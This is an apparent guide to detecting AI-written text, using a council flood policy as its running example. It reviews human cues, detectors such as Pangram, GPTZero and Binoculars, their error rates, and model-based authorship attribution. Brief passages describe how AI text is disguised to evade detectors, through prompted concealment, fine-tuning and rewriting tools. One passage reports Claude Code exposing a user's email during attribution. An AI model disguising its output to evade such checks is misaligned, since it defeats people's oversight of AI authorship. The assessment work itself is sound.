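The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of the explanations they gave for their verdicts, sentence structure in 35.9%, grammar and punctuation in 24.8%, originality in 23.7% and the quality of quotations in 22.3%. The inexperienced readers looked at some of the same things but drew the wrong conclusions. They treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experienced readers knew which fancy words models overuse. They also mistook a neutral tone for a sign of AI, which would lead them to misjudge most human-written policies.

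Single readers were much less reliable than the vote. One experienced reader wrongly flagged 12% of the human articles as AI-generated. Another had done well on GPT-4o's articles, but treated slang and contractions as proof of a human author and caught only 16.7% of o1-pro's. Voting works because the five readers relied on different cues and so made different mistakes. If five readers each wrongly flag 6% of human articles, and their mistakes are unrelated, three or more will wrongly flag the same article only about 0.2% of the time. Readers of a council policy might well make related mistakes, because the same official phrases could mislead all of them.

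The experiment also gave readers a more clear-cut choice than an assessor usually gets. Every article was supposed to be written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, and nobody had dictated facts to the model or corrected its draft. The experiment therefore doesn't show how the five readers would have judged a policy that the engineer dictated and a model worded.

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with models from 2026. The nearest recent evidence is *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), in which two raters looked for model-written answers to an online survey. They agreed on many but not all answers, and between them suspected 17.9%. They did well overall, but the researchers attributed this mostly to respondents making little effort to hide their use of a model, and expected the method to work only "for the moment".

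### Editing in both directions

Russell and colleagues also tested deliberate concealment. They paid their readers to list the clues they used, compiled the lists into a guidebook, and told o1-pro to write articles that would get past someone following it. The majority vote was still right every time, but the readers were less confident, and the one who trusted informal language caught none of the articles. A person revising a model's draft by hand can hide its origin better than a prompt can, since she can replace whole paragraphs and add things she knows.

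*LLM style* also describes work by Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), who trained models further on real tweets. This removed much of the difference in style between the models' tweets and people's. So a document without the signs may still be AI-generated, if someone adapted the model to the genre or edited the text carefully.

Light editing by a model does the opposite, adding the signs to human writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* reports that models asked for minimal edits to essays still increased adjectives by 40% to 87% and cut pronouns by 31% to 56%. An engineer who writes her whole policy herself and then asks a model to tidy it may hand in something that looks model-written. People can also produce the style unaided. The linguist Rodriguez Louro (2026) opened *Can you teach yourself to detect AI writing?* with her own imitation of a chatbot, then asked readers what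 had made them suspicious.

### The signs change with the models

Each laboratory's models have their own writing habits. In late 2026, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues showed leading models stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 models and asked which model had written each (*Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*). Claude Fable 5.2, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon named the right laboratory for about 98% or more of the texts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The researchers also asked the models to explain their answers, and collected the features that came up far more often for one laboratory than for the others.

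| Models | Content and stance | Style and punctuation |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT | Hedges claims; points out gaps in the evidence and leaves them unfilled; likes aphorisms | Curly quotation marks; no comma before the last item in a list |
| Anthropic's Claude | Treats opposing views charitably; packs opinion pieces with accurate detail; ends quietly | Spaces around dashes; short, punchy sentences in news and opinion pieces |
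| Google's Gemini | Invents named sources and quotations in news articles | Stacked adjectives, intensifiers and clichés; a mix of curly and straight quotation marks |

The table records the reasons the models gave, but they may have recognised the texts by something else. The profiles also overlap between companies. All three models attributed nearly all texts by two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, to Claude, possibly because their developers had trained them on Claude's output.

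Models from the same laboratory share some of their style from one version to the next. Fable 5.2 named the exact model for only one of 1,792 texts by 2026 models, but it usually named an older model from the same laboratory. Individual signs can date quickly, though. The readers Russell and colleagues hired thought that AI text avoided dashes. By October 2025, Wikipedia's guide, which FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) quotes, listed heavy use of em dashes as a sign of AI. The dataset *AI writing markers* lists "delve" as a marker for 2023 to mid-2024. An assessor using a two-year-old checklist may be looking for signs of a model that hardly anyone still uses.

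Hedging, too, once suggested a human writer and now suggests a model. Reinhart and colleagues cite earlier research in which GPT-4 used fewer expressions of certainty or doubt than people did, but in the late-2026 profiles, careful hedging is one of GPT's most recognisable habits. Suppose the flood policy states that gauge records before 2015 are incomplete and that the closing level is therefore provisional. In 2024 that sentence would have suggested an engineer who knew her data. A current model might write it without having seen any gauge records, so the assessor would have to ask for the records and check them.

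## Running an AI-text detector

A detector checks a document for far more signs of AI writing than a reader could keep in mind, and returns a label within seconds. In 2023 those labels were unreliable. By late 2026 the best detectors made very few mistakes on English prose written entirely by a person or entirely by a model. They are less reliable on text written or edited by both, and their labels describe only the wording.

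### Tests based on a model's probabilities

Early detectors relied on surprisal, a measure of how improbable each word is, because models tend to choose probable words. *GLTR* (Gehrmann, Strobelt and Rush, 2019) coloured each word of a text according to how highly a model ranked it among the possible next words. With the colours, untrained readers caught 72% of generated texts, up from 54% without them. The original version of GPTZero, now a commercial detector, also measured "burstiness", the variation in perplexity within a text, which tends to be greater in human writing.

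Perplexity tests go wrong when human writing is also predictable. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, give the example of the Declaration of Independence. It appears so often in training data that models assign its wording a high probability, so a perplexity test may flag it as AI-generated. A council policy that quotes a well-known law at length could be flagged for the same reason.

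DetectGPT, from 2023, compares a text with altered versions of itself. A second model replaces a few phrases at a time to produce, say, a hundred variants, and the detector calculates

discrepancy = average surprisal of the variants − surprisal of the original

A model usually writes something close to its most probable wording, so nearly any change makes the text less probable and the discrepancy is large. Changes to a person's wording make less difference on average. For example, a model-written flood policy might average 2.0 bits per token and its variants 2.6, a discrepancy of 0.6, while the engineer's own policy might average 3.4 and its variants 3.5, a discrepancy of 0.1. Researchers call this a curvature test because it checks whether the text is at a peak of probability.

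Binoculars, from 2024, uses two models to allow for unusual subject matter. Suppose the clerk asks a chatbot for a flood policy in the form of a pirate's log. Pirates and drainage seldom appear together, so the result might average 5 bits per token, which is high enough to look human on a plain perplexity test. Binoculars divides that figure by the average surprisal of one model's predictions, as scored by the other, at the same positions in the text. A low ratio suggests that a model wrote the text. If the divisor is 6 bits, the chatbot's log has a ratio of 0.83. A person's log might average 6.6 bits, which gives a ratio of 1.1 with the same divisor.

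Researchers still use such tests as a second check. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) ran Binoculars on English web pages but not on pages in other languages, because the detector had caught only 15% of the AI text in a non-English benchmark.

### Training a classifier

Most commercial detectors are now trained classifiers. The developer gives a neural network many texts labelled "human" or "AI" and adjusts it until its scores match the labels. Emi and Spero describe how they built an early version of Pangram:

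1. They collected about 28 million human-written documents from 2021 or earlier, when few could have come from a chatbot, and set 4 million of them aside for testing.
2. They had models write a counterpart to each human document they used for training. For a student essay, they asked a model for a suitable title, then for an essay of the same length with that title. Matching topic and length keeps the network from learning that, for example, long essays are human. They also removed openings like "Sure, here is an essay", which would have made the task too easy.
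3. They trained the network on about 360,000 texts. Adding more texts at random hardly helped. Even with a million, accuracy did not rise above 98%.
4. They ran the trained network on the rest of the human documents and collected the ones it wrongly flagged.
5. They added up to 10,000 of these mistakes from each type of writing to the training set, along with a new AI counterpart for each, and trained the network again. They repeated this until the results stopped improving.
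6. They calibrated the classifier on a separate set of 1,976 documents and measured its false-positive rate on the 4 million they had set aside.

Searching for mistakes made the largest difference, cutting the average false-positive rate across types of writing from 2.29% to 0.02%. Measuring a rate that low takes a very large test set. A classifier with a 0.02% rate would probably flag none of 1,000 human documents, but one with a rate five times as high would also flag none about a third of the time.

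The classifier outputs only a score, without an explanation. GPTZero works similarly but estimates a probability for each of three categories, "human", "mixed" and "AI written", and reports the most likely one.

### Grading AI editing

EditLens, which Pangram Labs presented in 2026 and uses in its later products, estimates how much an AI model has changed a text. The developers had models edit human documents, measured how much each edited version differed from the original, and trained a network to predict that difference from the edited version alone. An assessor usually doesn't have the original, so the network has to infer the amount of editing from the style of the text.

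The product then converts the score into a label. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026) gives the bands for that version: up to 0.25 is human, 0.25 to 0.5 is lightly AI-assisted, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderately AI-assisted, and 0.75 or more is AI. The developer chose these boundaries, and a text that scores 0.49 hardly differs from one that scores 0.51.

### Asking a general model

An assessor can also ask a chatbot whether AI wrote a document. In May 2026 the literary magazine *Granta* asked Claude whether AI had written a story that the magazine had published and that later won the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Many people mocked the magazine, but Desai and colleagues argue that its method would become reasonable only a few months later.

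With their own prompt, a model lists the features that point to a human or an AI, quotes a passage for each, weighs them, and then estimates what share of the prose AI produced. A document counts as AI if that share is at least 0.5. The model has no web access and no samples of known writing for comparison. This method costs $27 per 1,000 documents with GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with $376 for the commercial detector Pangram 4.1 at its standard price.

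Unlike a bare score, the model's explanations give the assessor something to check, but they can be wrong. Claude Opus 5.5's explanations sometimes cited a date from before chatbots existed as proof that a text was human-written. When it used this reasoning on texts that a model had written from a person's ideas, it judged the prose correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 80% for such texts overall. If a model's main reason for judging the flood policy human-written is that it discusses the 2019 floods, the assessor should disregard the verdict, since any chatbot can write about 2019.

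### Accuracy at the end of 2026

Desai and colleagues ran ten general models and three trained detectors on 36,427 documents from 24 public datasets, including student essays, news, fiction, peer reviews, academic writing and web pages. The table shows how well some of the systems judged the wording. The false-positive rates cover only the 9,687 English documents that the researchers were confident people had written. The last column covers texts that began with a person's ideas and that a model then wrote, rewrote or polished.

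| Detector | Fully AI-written texts caught | Human texts wrongly flagged | Human ideas in AI wording caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram 4.1 | 96.7% | 0.00% | Not scored |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 97.3% | 0.01% | 81.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98.6% | 0.10% | 82.4% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 98.9% | 0.10% | 83.3% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 93.4% | 2.15% | 62.5% |

Pangram 4.1 flagged none of the 9,687 human documents, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. A detector that makes no errors on that many documents could still have a true false-positive rate of up to about 0.03%, so the experiment can't show which of the two has the lower rate. These rates are for clean English text. The researchers excluded documents in other languages, because some might have been machine-translated, and web pages with added AI-written summaries.

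One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, whose systems had the lowest false-positive rates. This calls for some caution, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's models came close, and neither company has an author on the paper. The same researchers also measured how well models judge whose ideas a text contains, which is a separate task.

The models might have been trained on some of these public datasets. To check, the researchers tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol on 200 stories newer than their training data. The models' accuracy on the prose of these stories was at most 1.6 percentage points lower than on the older fiction. Results on recent news were less consistent. Pangram 4.1 flagged 188 of 1,000 American articles from November 2026, and Gemini 4 Carbon flagged only 78% of those 188. Nobody has established who wrote the articles, so either system could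 be wrong.

General-purpose models became good at detecting AI text very recently. On a sample of 860 documents, weighting each combination of human and AI words and ideas equally, GPT-4o from August 2024 correctly judged whether the prose was human or AI 55% of the time, barely better than guessing. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, reached 83%. Detection accuracy closely followed general capability. Desai and colleagues suggest that newer models also benefit from training on a web that contains a lot of AI text.

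### Why the old verdict is out of date

The belief that detectors don't work dates largely from 2023. A much-cited paper that year tested 14 tools and, according to Indicator, concluded that they were "neither accurate nor reliable". OpenAI withdrew its detector the same year because of its low accuracy. Other researchers found that detectors disproportionately flagged text by people writing in English as a second language.

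Jabarian and Imas (2025) independently audited three commercial detectors (Pangram, GPTZero and Originality.ai) and an older open-source classifier. They used 1,992 passages of news, blogs, consumer reviews, novels, restaurant reviews and résumés, and matched verified human text with AI-generated text. They reported false positives and missed AI texts separately, at a range of thresholds. The commercial detectors did far better than the 2023 tools had, and Pangram did best.

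Running a detector on text from before ChatGPT is another way to check its false-positive rate, because nearly every flag must be a mistake. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran GPTZero on 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, each containing five essays of 250 to 500 words. They counted an essay as flagged only if GPTZero labelled it "AI written" with high confidence. GPTZero flagged virtually none of the essays from the three admissions cycles before ChatGPT's release, but by the 2025 cycle it flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants. They found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate among international applicants.

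Results were less reassuring for web pages from before 2022. Visokay and colleagues found that a small, open version of Pangram flagged noticeably more of these pages than they estimated, after correction, contained AI text. The open version is not the commercial product, and web pages are messier than admissions essays, but a detector's low false-positive rate on essays doesn't guarantee a low rate on other documents. Masrour and colleagues report that Pangram 3.3 wrongly flagged 0.02% of human academic writing but 0.49% of human poetry. A flood policy may contain bullet points, instructions, technical manuals, reference lists and templated text, all of which they warn are more prone to false positives.

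The 2023 conclusion is therefore wrong for current detectors on several hundred words of unedited English prose. A clear "AI" label from a leading detector on such a passage is strong evidence that a model wrote the words, although the probability also depends on how common AI-written text is among the documents being checked.

### What "mixed" and "AI-assisted" mean

Intermediate labels are much harder to interpret, partly because companies define them differently. GPTZero labels a document "mixed" if it contains both human and AI text, but its "AI written" category includes human text that a model has rewritten. Pangram 4 separates AI-assisted text from mixed human and AI writing, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. An engineer who wrote a policy and had a model rewrite every sentence might therefore get "AI written" from GPTZero and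 "AI-assisted" from Pangram without either detector being wrong.

Researchers and companies also disagree about how much AI editing makes a text count as AI-written. Desai and colleagues labelled prose as AI if it had passed through a model at all. The lightest edits in one of their datasets changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing, so the researchers did not score it on those texts. If a model corrected twenty words in a thousand-word policy, the policy would count as AI under the researchers' definition and probably as human under Pangram's.

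AI editing also leaves fewer consistent signs than AI writing does. *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not* (2026) reports that "notably" appeared 27 times as often in AI-edited text as in human text, and "consequently" 21 times as often, but that none of the paper's 14 general measures of style captured these patterns. A detector that analyzes individual words can use them, but it has less evidence when the editing model adds none of the usual words.

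Two very different kinds of editing can produce the same score. *MixDetect* (2026) calculates the overall amount of AI editing as

amount = scope × intensity

Scope is how much of the text a model edited, and intensity is how heavily it edited those parts. Multiplying the two can give the same result for very different edits. If a model almost completely rewrites a fifth of the flood policy, the result is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If it lightly edits nearly all of the policy, the result is 0.9 × 0.2, which is also 0.18. The model may have written the whole underpass chapter in the first case and only tidied the grammar in the second. *MixDetect* tries to distinguish these cases by scoring individual words.

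A middling score also doesn't show whether the person or the model wrote the first draft. The *MixDetect* score rises when a model edits human text and falls when a person edits AI text, so an engineer's draft that a model heavily polished could score similarly to a model's draft that an engineer heavily corrected. An assessor would have to ask for the drafts to find out which had happened.

Pangram 4's numerical score has a further ambiguity. eesel AI's *Pangram 4 review* quotes the formula from the company's documentation:

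score = P(AI-generated) + 0.5 × P(AI-assisted)

P is the probability the detector gives to each category. The score is 0.5 both when the detector is certain that a text is AI-assisted and when it considers the text equally likely to be fully human or fully AI-generated, so a score of 0.5 does not mean that AI wrote half the words. The documentation also warns that the "confidence" rating is not a calibrated probability, so "high" can't be read as, say, 95%.

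Assessors should be even more cautious with labels on individual sentences or passages, because the surrounding text affects them. Las Vergnas submitted to Pangram 4.1 a PDF of an article that credited many passages to ChatGPT. Pangram classified the document as 93% human and placed some of the ChatGPT passages in segments it labelled human with high confidence. In other trials, sentences changed category when only the text around them changed. One article can't establish an error rate, but an assessor shouldn't use these labels to accuse someone of copying a particular sentence.

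Detectors can disagree even about texts with clear labels. *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025) compared Pangram and GPTZero on 1,000 newspaper articles. Of the 500 that Pangram labelled human, GPTZero agreed on 490. Of the 500 that Pangram labelled AI, GPTZero labelled only 392 as AI or mixed. Both detectors have changed since, but the comparison suggests that a "human" label from one tool doesn't disprove an "AI" label from another.

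### Naming the writer

The best models that Desai and colleagues tested can name many human authors from a single text, as well as recognise which laboratory's model wrote an AI-generated one. Claude Fable 5.2 correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,136 anonymous reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. The reviews had never been public, so the model could not have memorised who wrote them. It also named the reviewer for 78% of recent reviews from *Nature* Portfolio journals, and at least one co-author for 46% of new papers on language technology.

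Asking a language model who wrote a report could help an assessor check whether the claimed expert did. Suppose the council receives a flood study under the name of a prolific hydrologist. The assessor could remove her name and other identifying details, then ask the model to identify the author. On recent public texts, when Fable 5.2 gave an answer at least 25% confidence, it was right 87% of the time. If it named the hydrologist unprompted, that would be meaningful evidence that she had written at least some of the study. The assessor should not ask whether she wrote it, because that would give the model her name.

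The evidence could still mislead, because models use subject matter as well as style. A model might name the hydrologist because few other people study that river. When Claude Opus 5.5 was given only a paper's title and abstract and asked to name two researchers working on the problem, it named one of the paper's authors for 53% of 34 papers. With the full text, it identified an author for 76%. Models can also imitate particular people's writing. Opus 5.5 wrote Reddit comments in the style of 166 users whose names it recognized and whose real comments it could identify. For 45% of these users, it then attributed at least one of its own imitations to the user.

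If a model fails to name the expert, that is very weak evidence that she wasn't involved. Fable 5.2 named none of the ICML reviewers whose names it had rated as completely unfamiliar, and a town's drainage engineer has probably published too little for any model to recognise. The method therefore works best for well-known experts, though an assessor could often phone them instead.

Models are worst at identifying who wrote a text when the wording is AI-generated. Pangram flagged 770 of 1,559 recent public peer reviews as AI-generated, and the models named the author of only 1% to 4% of those. An expert who supplies every idea but has a model write them up may therefore be unrecognisable. But after Gemini 4 Argon rewrote papers to disguise their style, Opus 5.5 still identified an author for 31% of them, down from 35%. The same treatment cut accuracy on private peer reviews from about 41%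 to 15%, perhaps because reviews contain fewer clues about their author's own research.

The ability to identify a text's author also threatens people who need to stay anonymous, including peer reviewers and whistleblowers. The Claude models refused such requests most often, but still for fewer than 2% of documents. Deleting old posts doesn't remove what a model has already learned from them. An assessor who pastes an anonymous complaint into a chatbot to ask whether AI wrote it could expose the complainant with one more question. Editors and officials should therefore decide in advance not to ask who wrote such documents. Account details can also affect the answer. In an early run, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, quoted the account holder's email address while attributing a text that person had written. The researchers avoided this in nearly all their tests by using the programming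 interface, which doesn't pass on such details.

### Choosing the text and recording the result

Very short passages contain too little evidence for a detector to judge. Pangram's detector needs to see words in context, and in 2025 the company required at least 50 of them (Pangram, 2025). *Pangram 3.1* gives a minimum of 75 (Emi, Thai and colleagues, 2026). An assessor should use several hundred words where possible. For the flood policy, that means testing the chapters that explain why roads close, since the table of closing levels contains almost no prose.

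Pangram divides long documents into windows and labels each one, so the chance of at least one false positive grows with a document's length. If each window had a 0.04% chance of a false flag and the errors were independent, a human-written report of 40 windows would have about a 1.6% chance of at least one. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (2026) deals with this by calculating the share of a book's windows that Pangram does not label human. It describes a book as containing substantial AI text only if that share exceeds 25%. An assessor could do the same with a long report and treat one flagged window as a reason to read that page closely.

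Masrour and colleagues recommend using plain text or a Word file rather than a PDF, because extracting text from a PDF can introduce errors, such as mixing lines from two columns. They also advise removing headers, footers and instructions first. The assessor should leave out long quotations and reference lists as well, then check that the extracted sentences are intact. The assessor should not correct spelling or grammar, because that would change the evidence.

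It is safest to act only on a clear "AI" label. Epoch AI, a research organisation, similarly counts an AI passage as caught in its comparison of detectors only if the detector returns a clear "AI" verdict. If the label is "mixed" or "AI-assisted", it makes sense to ask the author which parts a model worked on and ask to see an earlier draft. The same questions are appropriate after a clear "AI" label if the council permits AI writing and only wants to know whether the engineer was involved.

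A second detector helps most if it works differently from the first. Visokay and colleagues did not count commercial Pangram 4 as an independent check on the open version, because the two tended to make the same mistakes. A trained classifier and a general model are a better pair. The assessor should choose both before seeing any results, since someone who keeps trying detectors until one returns "AI" will accuse more innocent people.

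Finally, the assessor should save the exact text tested, the date, the full output and the detector's version, plus the prompt and reasoning setting if a general model was used. Versions can change within days. Pangram Labs released Pangram 3.3 on 13 May 2026, changed how it divided longer documents on 15 May, and issued a correction on 18 May that altered a small share of results. It released 3.3 partly because its detector had been labelling some text from the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human, as the company acknowledged. An unchanged policy document might therefore have passed in early May and failed two weeks later.

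## Where detectors fail and what no detector can do

A detector is most accurate on text like the examples its developers trained and tested it on. Its error rates can rise steeply when a new model appears, when a model has polished a person's prose, or when a document is full of formulas or in a language the developers neglected. Retraining fixes some of these failures, but others are mathematical, because the difference between human and AI writing limits how accurately any detector can tell them apart.

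### New models

Existing detectors may not recognise text from new models. In *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing*, Nakajima and Mizuno (2026) had 23 model versions rewrite each of 4,000 abstracts that the journal *PNAS* published between 2009 and 2018. The versions came from OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba and dated from June 2023 to August 2026. Each model reduced an abstract to its key points, then expanded them into a new abstract, which therefore presented human ideas in the model's wording.

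The researchers trained small classifiers on these pairs and set each threshold to flag 1% of human abstracts. Classifiers trained on a model's own rewrites caught a median of 99.9% of them across the 23 versions. Classifiers trained only on the same company's older models caught more than 85% of the rewrites for 18 of the 20 versions that had a predecessor in the study.

It failed badly on the other two. Classifiers trained only on OpenAI's earlier models caught 26.6% of GPT-5's rewrites. A classifier trained on Meta's earlier Llama models caught more than 99% of Llama 4's rewrites, but after further training on Llama 4 it caught only 3.8% of those by Muse-Glimmer, Meta's next model. Detection held up through several releases and then dropped sharply at one, so an assessor can't judge from a detector's age whether it still works.

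Vocabulary seems to account for much of the pattern. Nakajima and Mizuno compared how often each model used each word, on a scale from 0 (identical frequencies) to 1 (no words in common). The further apart two models were, the worse a classifier trained on one did on the other, with a rank correlation of −0.85. The vocabularies of GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer differed most from those of their closest predecessors. Classifiers trained on newer models also failed on older ones. Those trained on the three GPT-5.6 models caught at most 0.2% of GPT-4's rewrites, which would matter to anyone using a newly built detector on a policy from 2023.

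An institution might respond by running a separate detector for every model and flagging a document if any of them does. Using all 23 caught at least 98.6% of each model's rewrites. It also flagged 11.9% of human abstracts, although each detector alone flagged only 1%. If the detectors' mistakes had been unrelated, the figure would have been about 21%, but several detectors sometimes flagged the same abstract. A single detector trained on rewrites from all 23 models flagged only 0.8% of human abstracts but missed 33.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites. Setting one stricter threshold for the 23 detectors together brought false positives down to about the same level, but they still missed about one in six.

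Nakajima and Mizuno also tested Pangram 3.3.2, which institutions were using at the time. It flagged one of 5,000 human abstracts, but it labelled 79.8% of Muse-Glimmer's rewrites fully human. It missed 6.5% of GPT-5's, possibly because Pangram's developers had trained it on GPT-5's output by then. Its miss rate ranged from 26.5% in the social sciences to 45.2% in the health sciences. Pangram retired this version on 30 September 2026, and Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of fully AI-written texts in the late-2026 comparison described earlier. That comparison used other kinds of text, though, and the next unusual model could evade Pangram 4.1 as Muse-Glimmer evaded 3.3.2.

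These were short abstracts from one journal, and the researchers tested no Claude models. The share of AI text that Pangram missed varied widely by model, with no clear trend between older and newer ones, while its false-positive rate stayed near zero. A "human" label is therefore much weaker evidence than an "AI" label. In 2026, the NeurIPS machine-learning conference relied on Pangram's "AI" labels to screen one of its tracks and rejected 178 submissions, 18.4% of the total, without review.

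### Human writing that a model has polished

Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, collected 642 published abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology, about half from 2013 to 2015 and the rest from 2023 to 2025. They had Gemini 3 Flash write three new versions of each abstract, giving it different material each time, and ran the originals and the new versions through Pangram 3.2 and GPTZero. They counted a score of at least 0.5 as a flag. The table gives the results for the older abstracts, which people must have written.

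| Version of the abstract | Flagged by Pangram | Flagged by GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Original, unchanged | 0% | 0% |
| Model improved the abstract | 64.4% | 37.6% |
| Model improved the abstract with the article to hand | 80.1% | 45.4% |
| Model wrote a new abstract from the article | 97.4% | 84.3% |

For improved versions of the newer abstracts, using the abstract alone, the figures were 80.1% for Pangram and 48.5% for GPTZero.

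Whether these flags are mistakes depends on what the assessor wants to find. Suppose the town's engineer writes a flood policy and a model improves her prose. If the council bans AI wording, a 64.4% flag rate means that Pangram catches about two-thirds of offenders. If the council allows polishing, Pangram would wrongly flag that same share of honest authors. Karr and colleagues report the number both ways, as a detection rate and as a false-positive risk.

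The editing was also heavier than "polishing" suggests. The instructions were to improve the prose, make it sound more human and change at least something, and they did not limit the model to grammar. Pangram 3.3 labels scores between 0.5 and 0.75 "moderately AI-assisted", and if version 3.2 used similar bands, some of the flags described the editing correctly. But a flag at 0.5 doesn't distinguish an abstract that a model improved from one that it wrote from scratch, and a council that allows only the first needs to tell them apart.

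Researchers found a similar result when they had a model polish letters from a dermatology journal for readability. Du and Koga (2025), in *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection*, note that detectors classed 97% to 100% of the original letters as human but flagged 75% to 85% of the polished ones, though only 15% to 25% with high confidence. They also object that the study treated authors at American institutions as native English speakers, when many may have grown up speaking another language. Shue, Jairath and Hu (2025) reply in *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* that detectors flagged the polished letters at these rates whatever the authors' language background.

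Detectors can learn to distinguish text that a model polished from text it wrote, at least in the laboratory. In *SnapJudge*, Huang, Pruthi and Dhingra (2026) first built detectors with two labels, which flagged about 17% to 42% of peer reviews that people wrote and a model polished. They then trained versions with a third label, "AI-polished". On a public collection of peer reviews, these labeled 90% to 100% of model-written reviews AI-generated, but at most 3% of polished ones. On real papers, however, the detectors rarely used the third label. They labeled at most 1.1% of recent research passages polished in any month, but up to 31.1% AI-generated. Huang and colleagues suggest that people now use models for much more than polishing. Alternatively, real polishing may differ from the training examples, which were all produced with a single rewriting instruction.

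Detectors can also miss AI text that software has rewritten to avoid detection. When Karr and colleagues tried one commercial rewriting tool, both detectors missed nearly all the AI text, although nobody checked whether the rewritten abstracts still meant the same thing. Detectors may therefore be more likely to flag a draft that an engineer wrote and openly had a model tidy than a policy that a clerk generated entirely with AI and then disguised.

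### Second-language and professionally edited writing

The best-known evidence that detectors are unfair comes from *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023). The researchers ran seven detectors on 91 essays that people had written for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the essays as AI-generated. All seven flagged the same 18 essays, and 89 were flagged by at least one. The same detectors were almost perfect on essays by American eighth-graders.

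The essays that all seven detectors flagged had unusually low perplexity, meaning their wording was easy to predict. Second-language writing often has low perplexity, and early detectors used it as a sign of AI. Schnell reports that when ChatGPT revised the essays' vocabulary, the average false-positive rate fell to 11.6%, so AI editing made the essays less likely to be flagged as AI-written.

Later tests suggest that the problem is avoidable. Schnell also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues (2024), who built detectors specifically for essays from the GRE, an American graduate admissions test. The detectors separated human from ChatGPT essays almost perfectly and did not disadvantage non-native writers. The admissions-essay study described earlier also found no such gap for international applicants. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026), the detection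 company Turnitin reported that its detector showed a significant gap only on texts shorter than its 300-word minimum. Although this finding comes from the vendor, it is a good reason not to test short passages.

Comparing groups of writers leaves room for other explanations, since the groups may also differ in topic or education. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, avoided this problem by comparing two versions of each document. An editing company supplied 135,389 manuscripts by non-native speakers, each in its original form and after a native speaker had edited it. The company let editors use software to check grammar but not to rewrite. The researchers ran 13 publicly available detectors on both versions. They calculated false-positive rates only on manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, before ChatGPT could have affected many of them.

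| Detector | Original manuscripts flagged | Edited manuscripts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Log-rank | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| RADAR | 88.3% | 86.4% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| LastDE+ | 19.9% | 27.3% |
| MAGE | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The range in the table is wide partly because Park and colleagues converted every detector's output to a scale from 0 to 1 and used 0.5 as the threshold for all of them. A detector that flagged every document might have been useful with a different threshold.

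The difference between the two columns is better evidence, because the author and content stayed the same. Human editing made LastDE+ more likely to flag the text as AI-generated and MAGE less likely, and for most of the 13 detectors the scores changed more when editors had changed more of the text. So these detectors' scores depended on polish as well as on whether a person or an AI wrote the text. Park and colleagues suggest that editing makes prose more fluent and therefore more predictable, which would raise scores on detectors that measure predictability. They tested no commercial detectors, and one of the researchers works for the editing company. Still, if the engineer pays a copy-editor to improve her English, her score on some detectors could rise even though no AI was involved.

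### Mathematics and less common languages

Mathematical writing is difficult for detectors built for ordinary prose. Huang and colleagues removed proofs from papers that predate ChatGPT and had models write replacements with the rest of each paper in view. Pangram 4 caught only 32.4% of the proofs by leading models when given text extracted from a PDF, and 36.3% when given LaTeX, the code in which mathematicians write their papers. It caught 69.4% of model-written ordinary paragraphs from the same kind of paper when given extracted text.

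The threshold caused part of the problem. When Huang and colleagues reset it to allow 0.1% false positives, Pangram's detection rate on extracted proofs rose to 65.6%. Training accounted for most of the rest. Their own detector for extracted text caught 87.7% at the same false-positive rate. A version that uses an image of the page caught 91.8%, probably because extraction scrambles formulas while an image preserves their layout. The detectors also caught most of the AI proofs that a model had judged correct, and flagged none of the human proofs it had judged wrong. They were responding to how the proofs were written, so their labels did not indicate whether a proof was correct.

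Detectors trained on English can do worse than chance in another language. For *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?*, Ozaman (2026) assembled 3,811 Kazakh passages that predate ChatGPT, along with AI-generated ones. One public detector flagged 81.4% of the human passages it was tested on and tended to rate human writing as more AI-like than AI writing. Another flagged 79.6% of student reports and essays, while a third flagged nothing, human or AI. After Ozaman reset the thresholds to flag about 1% of human text, none of the five detectors caught more than 1.3% of the AI passages.

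Training on Kazakh helped a great deal, but the AI passages in the training data were shorter than the human ones, so the detectors apparently learned to treat brevity as a sign of AI. One of them flagged 7.6% of full-length human passages but 24.4% of 50-word extracts. Ozaman then corrected for length and other problems. The final detector flagged 0.9% of human passages and caught 85.2% of text by models whose output it had trained on, but only 61.3% of text by two models built for Kazakh. Ozaman had seen test results while choosing the final settings, so these figures may slightly overstate its accuracy.

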